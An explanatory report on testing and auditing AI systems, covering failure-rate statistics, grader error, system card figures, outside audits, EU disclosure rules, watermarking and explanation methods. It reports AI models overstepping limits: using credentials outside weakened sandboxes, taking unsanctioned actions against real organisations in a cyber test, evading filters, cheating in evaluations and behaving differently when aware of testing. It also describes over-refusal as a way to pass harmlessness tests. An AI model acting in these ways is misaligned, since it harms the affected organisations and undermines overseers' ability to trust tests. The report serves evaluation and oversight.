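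The runs must also be independent. Running 300 scenarios 1,000 times each gives 300,000 transcripts but covers only 300 situations. If the department picked those situations at random and none of them led to a failure, up to 1% of the situations that claimants bring could still cause a failure. For a rare failure that depends on a claimant's circumstances, new scenarios are far more useful than repeated runs.

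Some harms are too rare to test this way. If the department allowed the assistant to encourage a claimant's suicidal plans in at most one conversation in 10 million, it would need 30 million clean runs, as many conversations as the assistant has in three years. It would need far fewer if it tested only conversations in which the harm could happen. Suppose claimants mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation in 2,000. The assistant would then meet the limit if it failed in no more than one in 5,000 of those conversations, and 15,000 clean runs would be enough to show that.

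The saving depends on the one-in-2,000 rate, which the department would have to estimate from its telephone line. If people confide in a chatbot more readily than in a caseworker, the true rate could be several times higher, and the assistant would need to fail proportionately less often in those conversations.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A caseworker reading 300,000 transcripts at two minutes each would need 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. A model can grade them much faster, but its mistakes can easily outnumber the actual failures in the transcripts.

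Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, and that it flags 3% of all transcripts. If the true failure rate is *p*, then

0.90*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.03

and *p* is about 1.1%. In 10,000 transcripts there would be about 114 real failures, of which the grader would catch 102. It would also flag 198 good answers. Two-thirds of the "failures" in the supplier's report would be nothing of the kind.

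This correction works only if the department knows the grader's error rates accurately. If the grader wrongly flagged 1.5% of good answers, the same 3% would mean a true rate of 1.7%. If it wrongly flagged 2.5%, the true rate would be about 0.6%. So the department needs a large sample of answers graded by caseworkers, including plenty of failures.

At a limit of one failure in 100,000 runs, correcting the grader's total can't work, because in 300,000 runs the grader would flag about 6,000 good answers, while an assistant exactly at the limit would produce three failures. People would have to read the flagged answers, which would take about 200 hours. This would remove most of the false alarms but wouldn't recover the failures that the grader missed. To allow for missed failures, the department would need about 333,000 runs in which its staff confirmed no failure.

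AISI took a similar approach when it looked for AI models cheating in its evaluations. It revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those.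 The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search that missed a quarter of all incidents would still have about a 32% chance of catching all four, and known cases may be easier to find than unknown ones. The incident rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Such an incident could hardly have happened in most of the larger collection's runs, so the lower rate does not mean that the models were safer.

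More graders won't solve the problem if they all make the same mistake. If the assistant and the grader both learned last year's benefit rates, the grader will approve last year's figures. The department should give the grader the correct answer for each scenario, so that it only has to compare the assistant's answer with the correct one.

### Reading the figures in a system card

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps an AI system away from everything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and tested how its models behaved inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

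Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported this as an improvement, which is clearly right in comparison with Mythos 5. A gap between 39% and 3.1% would be convincing even with 100 scenarios for each model. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is different. With 1,000 scenarios each, the two models would have failed in 31 and 33 cases. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance between repeated tests, is

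√(0.031 × 0.969/1,000 + 0.033 × 0.967/1,000) ≈ 0.0079

or about 0.8 percentage points. The observed difference is 0.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 1.3 points in favour of Opus 5.5, so the test can't establish which model is better. To detect a real difference of 0.2 points reliably (with an 80% chance), Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios for each model. Running both models on the same scenarios and comparing them case by case could reduce that number.

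System cards sometimes show whether a difference in test results is larger than the margin of error. Anthropic, for example, reported that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election questions, but within the margin of error. A buyer comparing two suppliers should expect the same information from both and ignore differences smaller than the margin.

The testers left an opening in every scenario, so the 3.1% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of its sandbox in 3.1% of ordinary tasks. If one ordinary task in 10,000 offered such an opening, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would use the opening in about three tasks in a million. If poor security left an opening in every task, the rate could be close to 3%. The test measures how the model tends to respond to an opening, so a buyer still has to find out how many openings its own systems leave.

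Anthropic found much lower rates when it monitored internal use of Opus 5. The Opus 5 system card reports that the model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. The same model used outside credentials or files in 39% of the sandbox scenarios, but the two findings are compatible because one task can involve hundreds of responses, most of which present no opportunity for such behaviour. However, the monitoring covered only Anthropic's own staff, and the count includes only the attempts it detected.

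A third set of results for Mythos 5 comes from AISI, which asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

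| Setting | Behaviour counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 | Using outside credentials or files | 39% of scenarios |
| Weakened sandbox, Opus 5.5 | Using outside credentials or files | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 | Using outside credentials or files | 3.1% of scenarios |
| AISI cyber test, Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations | 9 of 43 runs |
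| Use inside Anthropic, Opus 5 | Attempts to get round restrictions or access a service illegitimately | Under 0.01% of monitored responses |

Anthropic's tests before release had given little warning of this. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. By September it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves some credit for raising its estimate publicly, but the episode is a reason to treat good pre-release results as provisional.

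The incident also showed that a test can do harm. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The benefits department faces a smaller version of this problem. If its assistant can open or change claimants' records, testers should give it invented claimants and a copy of the database, and make sure it can't send real letters.

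These sandbox figures don't help much in judging whether the assistant gives correct advice on housing support. They would matter more if the department let it work on claims by itself.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A precise result can still be badly wrong if the scenarios don't resemble real use. The assistant in the earlier example answers 99 in 100 pension questions correctly but only 80 in 100 questions about housing support. A test with nine pension questions for every housing question would give an error rate of 2.9%. If claimants ask about the two equally often, the true rate is 10.5%, and more runs of the same test would not correct the result.

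To correct a known imbalance, the department can calculate a failure rate for each kind of question and weight it by how often claimants ask that kind. It should do the same for languages and for long conversations, and set a minimum number of scenarios for small groups. Weighting cannot account for situations that nobody thought to include. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation, that a model might misbehave only in particular contexts that are harder to find than the company expects.

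Benchmarks also may not measure the quality they are named after, a problem researchers call a lack of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Around half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but didn't define them clearly. Only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models, so many published rankings may rest on differences as small as the one between 3.1% and 3.3%.

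Eriksson and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarking in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*. Recurring problems included test questions that had leaked into training data and developers who tuned their models to the test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after building a more capable model, which might also be more dangerous.

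A test of harmlessness has another flaw if it counts only harmful answers, because a system can do well by refusing to answer. An assistant that told every claimant to telephone a caseworker would pass the department's test, since it would never misstate anyone's entitlement, but it would be useless. The department should therefore also count how often the assistant fails to answer a question it could have answered correctly, and set a limit.

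AILuminate avoids some of these faults, since it defines its hazards and keeps half of its prompts secret. But most of its prompts are requests that a chatbot should handle cautiously, while the assistant's most likely serious failure is a wrong answer to an innocent question. A supplier could truthfully advertise a "Very Good" safety grade for an assistant that gets one housing question in five wrong. A few thousand scenarios based on the department's own telephone enquiries are better evidence about such errors than any general benchmark.

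A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better as a result, so even realistic scenarios can make it look safer than it is. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's own analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, according to cheema.

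## Checks by outside auditors and government testers

Most of the results in a system card come from the company selling the model. Its staff know the model best, but they have a launch date to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early. Several kinds of outsiders can check a developer's claims, and they differ in who chooses them and how much access they get.

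| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can see | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | Provider | Provider | Potentially everything | Whoever the provider or the law decides |
| Accredited certifier | Provider | Provider | Management records and staff | The public sees the certificate, the provider keeps the full report |
| EU notified body | Provider, from an approved list | Provider | Technical documents and data, and the model itself if necessary | Provider and national authorities |
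| Private evaluator | Usually the developer | Developer, donors or a buyer | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract |
| Government institute | Government, with the developer's agreement | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Government and developer, with a public summary in some cases |

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments under EU law. These bodies already assess many medical devices and will check the AI inside them. Of the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body. Even then, a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards can choose to assess itself, so outside checks could become less common as more standards are published. The supplier of the benefits assistant does not need a notified body.

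Private evaluators have usually seen much less than a notified body is entitled to see. According to Brundage and colleagues, most had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts that let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some developers didn't name the evaluators in their system cards.

Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The institutes depend on developers for access, though not for money. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that in April 2026 AISI could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that companies don't have to act on what the testers find.

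Unlike a member of the public, the benefits department can choose and pay an auditor itself, and write into the supplier's contract that the auditor may inspect the test records and publish its findings. But the supplier probably rents its model from a frontier developer and can't see inside it, which limits what the auditor could learn. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. This matters less for wrong answers about housing support, because the auditor can test the complete assistant for them.

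### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditor can be in the audit's conclusion. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high confidence that its safeguards are poor.

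| Level | Duration | Main access | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; test logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
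| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the internals of all models; authority to examine any concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | No |

Suppose a supplier tells its auditor that it ran every housing test on the version claimants will use. At AAL-1 the auditor largely has to trust this claim. At AAL-2 the auditor would rerun a sample of the tests and compare statistical patterns in the answers to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. This would catch many honest mistakes, but a supplier determined to deceive the auditor might still pass, and only AAL-4 is designed to rule out serious deception.

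The distinction between error and fraud comes from financial auditing, which is also the main source of warnings about how audits can fail. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals despite having outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues use them to show what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, because a specialist auditor would have only a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and finding ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

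An audit can also be accurate but examine the wrong model. A developer has many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so a clean result for the best-known model may be weak evidence about the company as a whole. Audits also go out of date when a supplier changes the model or its instructions, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

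Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote such checks, so they have an interest in arguing for more auditing. The contributors also count a review by METR, where three of them work, among the first AAL-1 audits.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. In 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone is prepared for them.

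According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for information and remove anything non-public from the published text. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment therefore had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and computing records, but lacked the direct testing that even AAL-1 includes.

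METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. On that guess, AI would have added about 0.8 times the old rate if the pace has doubled, or 0.24 times if the pace is only 1.3 times the old one.

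METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes measures of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

Readers can still examine the part based on benchmarks. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. All of these figures are above 1, so the published evidence supports the claim that progress sped up. It doesn't establish that the rate roughly doubled, and for that claim readers have to rely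 on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody outside can see.

Readers have even less evidence for judging whether the acceleration will continue, because the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. The assessment also doesn't show that Anthropic devotes enough resources to safety. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This shows how much a voluntary audit depends on the company's continued agreement, though it isn't evidence that the division was bad.

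The comparison between Anthropic's public and private statements was probably the most useful result. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up in research from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have imagined a lower one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

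Outsiders can also improve a company's reasoning when they accept its conclusion. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, but judged that Anthropic's report didn't establish this. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Whether METR is independent enough is a separate dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published two months before the November assessment, argued that it is not a meaningful check. It cited METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that an accountant in that position might have to withdraw. METR also has few staff for the job, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that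 one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

Money seems to be a smaller problem than access, which is harder to replace. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges is right about the lack of authority, but an evaluator that publicly disputes a company's account of its own threshold is doing more than he expected. Anthropic also widened METR's access in October, a few weeks before the assessment came out, though it can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in the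 company's offices.

An official body could read the parts of a report that are withheld from the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. That would protect trade secrets from competitors while letting someone with legal powers check whether the redactions hide anything the public needs to know.

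### Compulsory audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City has required audits of one kind of AI since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The auditor compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The fine for a first violation is up to $500. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

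Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published report may not use such a tool, may think its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law, and an applicant can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

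*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law. It found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor and reported that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. The number of complaints is a poor measure of compliance because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool screened them. Complaints could also fail to reach the department, because operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's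 auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

New York's experience is better evidence about the design of its law than about auditing itself. A better law would require every employer that uses hiring software to declare it, including those that think they are exempt. The regulator could then check the declared tools against the published audits without waiting for an applicant to complain.

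### The case against compulsory audits

From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, so they will no longer be able to refuse one. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law with this requirement. A yearly audit may still miss a lot, since developers now release several models a year.

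The best argument against such a duty is that nobody yet knows how to do the most important part of the work. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" may be premature. Her scepticism carries weight because she works at METR, though she was giving her own views. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could confirm or refute, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only reflect training to the test. A law that requires a verdict anyway could push auditors towards checking whatever is easy to check.

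Many of the company's other claims are easier to check. An auditor can establish whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether it followed its own safety framework and whether its public account matches its private one. METR checked Anthropic's reports in this way and found problems. A legal audit requirement could therefore start with facts and procedures, and leave out any overall judgment of safety until the methods improve.

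Opponents can also object that there are too few qualified auditors. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks to examine one question at one company. If ten developers each needed four investigations of that size a year, the work would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or 24 people working full-time. That is a small number, but they would have to understand unpublished training data well enough to argue with the people who produced it, and developers are competing to hire anyone who can. The shortage is therefore mostly of expertise, and better pay and guaranteed demand for audits might ease it by 2028. Government can't easily fill the gap alone, because it also struggles to recruit such people. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision.

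False reassurance is harder to deal with. Accountants call the difference between what an audit covers and what the public thinks it covers the "expectations gap", and it persists after a century of financial auditing. A developer could pass an AAL-1 audit of one model and advertise itself as "independently audited". Requiring such advertisements to state the audit's level and scope would help buyers who read carefully, but probably not most claimants.

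Waiting for mature methods also has risks. American law required safety approval for new medicines only after a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people in 1937. A voluntary system also lets careless developers avoid the expense and embarrassment of an audit that careful ones accept. That is a good reason to require a narrow audit of facts for frontier developers now, provided that a regulator sees the unredacted result and can penalise a company for withholding evidence.

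## Building in transparency

Although an auditor can spend weeks in a supplier's records, a claimant usually sees only the assistant's answer. Engineers can show more of the system to claimants, caseworkers and buyers. They can tell people when AI is in use, document the model, explain individual decisions, keep the model's written reasoning or inspect its internal workings. The information these methods provide can be incomplete or false, so the people who rely on it need a way to check it.

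### Notice that AI is in use

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required several kinds of notice since 2 August 2026. Some duties fall on the provider and others on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system:

| What the duty covers | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people | Provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | The use of AI is obvious |
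| Systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the original |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | None beyond law enforcement |
| Deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for; lighter rules for art and satire |

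All four duties also have an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. The exception doesn't cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. It applies only if an average user would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI, and a provider can't rely on it where children, elderly people or people with disabilities may use the system and find this less obvious. The benefits assistant therefore needs a notice. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a general statement that the website uses AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings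 such as legal advice and complaints handling. The assistant must also identify itself as AI whenever a claimant asks.

The first duty covers only direct contact. If a caseworker drafts a reply with AI, reviews it properly and sends it herself, this rule doesn't require her to tell the claimant. A separate rule requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

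Notice is the easiest kind of transparency to check, because an inspector can look for it on the website. A breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Labels on AI-made content

Marking AI-made content is harder because the mark has to stay with the content after it leaves the provider's website. Providers can attach signed metadata, a digital record of how a file was made, but a screenshot won't include it. They can also add a watermark, a pattern in the content that software can detect but people don't notice.

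Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described one way to watermark text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the model more likely to choose from one of them. A detector with the key counts how many words come from the favoured half. In 200 words of ordinary writing, the count would be about 100, and rarely more than 115. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, the count would be about 140, which would almost never happen by chance. In a 20-word answer, the same watermark would give a count of about 14, but ordinary writing of that length reaches 14 about 6% of the time. Short answers from the benefits assistant would therefore be hard to identify reliably.

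Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. On that day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. This is a failure to comply, because the Commission's guidelines treat a mark as insufficient if no detector is available.

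Detection of AI-generated images and video is more advanced but still poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies in August 2026, just after the European rules and a similar Californian law took effect. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for six of them and fooled all but one.

Most people will never use a detector, so a lot depends on whether social media platforms read the marks and display a label. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* tested five platforms in March 2026 by posting more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October.

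Much of the problem seems to be poor coordination. For example, Meta sits on the steering committee of an industry group that had promoted the use of certain metadata, but Meta's own generator did not appear to attach it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). The technology can therefore work when the generator and the platform both support it.

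With labelling this patchy, a missing label is weak evidence that an image is real. Suppose one in five images on a platform is AI-made and the platform never labels a real image as AI-made. If it labels 67% of the AI images, about 8% of the unlabelled images are AI-made. If it labels 14%, as Instagram did, the figure is about 18%, only slightly below the 20% a viewer would assume without labels. Someone who wants to deceive can also use a generator that adds no marks.

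The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling by the end of July 2026. The code asks providers to combine several layers of marking in case one is lost. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, describes partnerships on Google's watermark with companies including OpenAI and Apple, which could eventually let one detector recognise content from several generators. But Article 50 places no duty on platforms that only distribute other people's content. California plans to cover large platforms in 2027 or 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

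### Documentation of the model

A developer can document what data it trained a model on, how it tested the model and how people may use it. The department needs some of this information to interpret a supplier's claims, for instance to rule out that the training data included the test questions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. An indicator might be whether the company discloses the size of its training data or names the outside bodies that tested the model before release. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

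The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. They also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall roughly half as large.

Even so, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies its researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

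A high transparency score shows that a company published information, but that information may be wrong. IBM's score of 95 isn't evidence that its models are safer than Google's. To check the information, outsiders need the kind of access that auditors negotiate, or they have to repeat the developer's tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to repeat them.

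Companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open than those that sell to consumers, and took the top three places, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. The department can use the same leverage by writing the documents it needs into the contract, including a log of changes to the model.

### Explaining a single decision

General documentation doesn't explain why a system rejected a particular person. Developers often use Shapley values to explain individual decisions by models that score people from a list of inputs, such as a lender's. Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed to it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group.

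Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50%. The model uses two inputs, income and existing debt, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 60% |
| Low income | 80% | 20% |

The average score is 60%. An applicant with a low income and high debt scores 20%, and the Shapley calculation divides the missing 40 points between her two inputs. It adds them one at a time, in both possible orders:

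| Order | Score after the first input | Score after both | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 50% | 20% | −10 | −30 |
| Debt, then income | 40% | 20% | −20 | −20 |
| Average | | | −15 | −25 |

The 50% is the average score of everyone with a low income, and the 40% is the average score of everyone with high debt. The two final shares add up to exactly 40 points. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the shares or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

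Shapley values divide up the model's prediction but don't predict the effect of changing an input, so the applicant could easily misread the result. Clearing her debt would raise her score to 80%. If she saw that debt had lowered her score by 25 points, she might think that clearing it would raise the score only to 45%, which is still too low for a loan.

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what change would have altered the decision, such as "you would have been accepted if your debt had been low". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can give them without revealing its model. An auditor can easily check one by changing that input, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes.

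In this example, "you would have been accepted if your income had been high" is equally true, and the bank could choose to give whichever explanation is less embarrassing for it or less useful to her. Even a useful explanation doesn't guarantee that she will be accepted next year, because the bank may have replaced the model by the time she has paid off her debt.

European law already leans towards explanations of this kind. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that sending her a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

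### When explanations mislead

Small technical choices can change a Shapley explanation a great deal. Suppose another bank's model uses only income, giving 20% to people with low incomes and 100% to everyone else, with an average of 60%. Everyone at this bank with a low income also has high debt. For a low-income applicant, one common version of the method assigns the full 40-point shortfall from the average to income. Another accounts for the link between income and debt and assigns 20 of those points to debt, which the model never used. Both versions are mathematically sound, but they measure different things, and a refused applicant is unlikely to know which one the bank ran.

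Experiments have found similar problems. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) that tiny changes to an input could substantially alter the explanation while barely changing the prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods.

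Explanations can also conceal deliberate discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided real cases by race, but two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP (the main software for Shapley values), often attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore test the decisions themselves and treat the supplier's explanations as leads.

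None of these methods suits the benefits assistant very well, because its input is a conversation. A claimant would learn little from a Shapley value for each word of her question. Asking the assistant for its reasons is an appealing alternative.

### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users may see the reasoning in full, in summary or not at all. If the reasoning were a complete account of what led to the answer, a caseworker could spot a bad reason in it, such as the model treating a claimant as ineligible because she sounded unsure.

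Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably swayed it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

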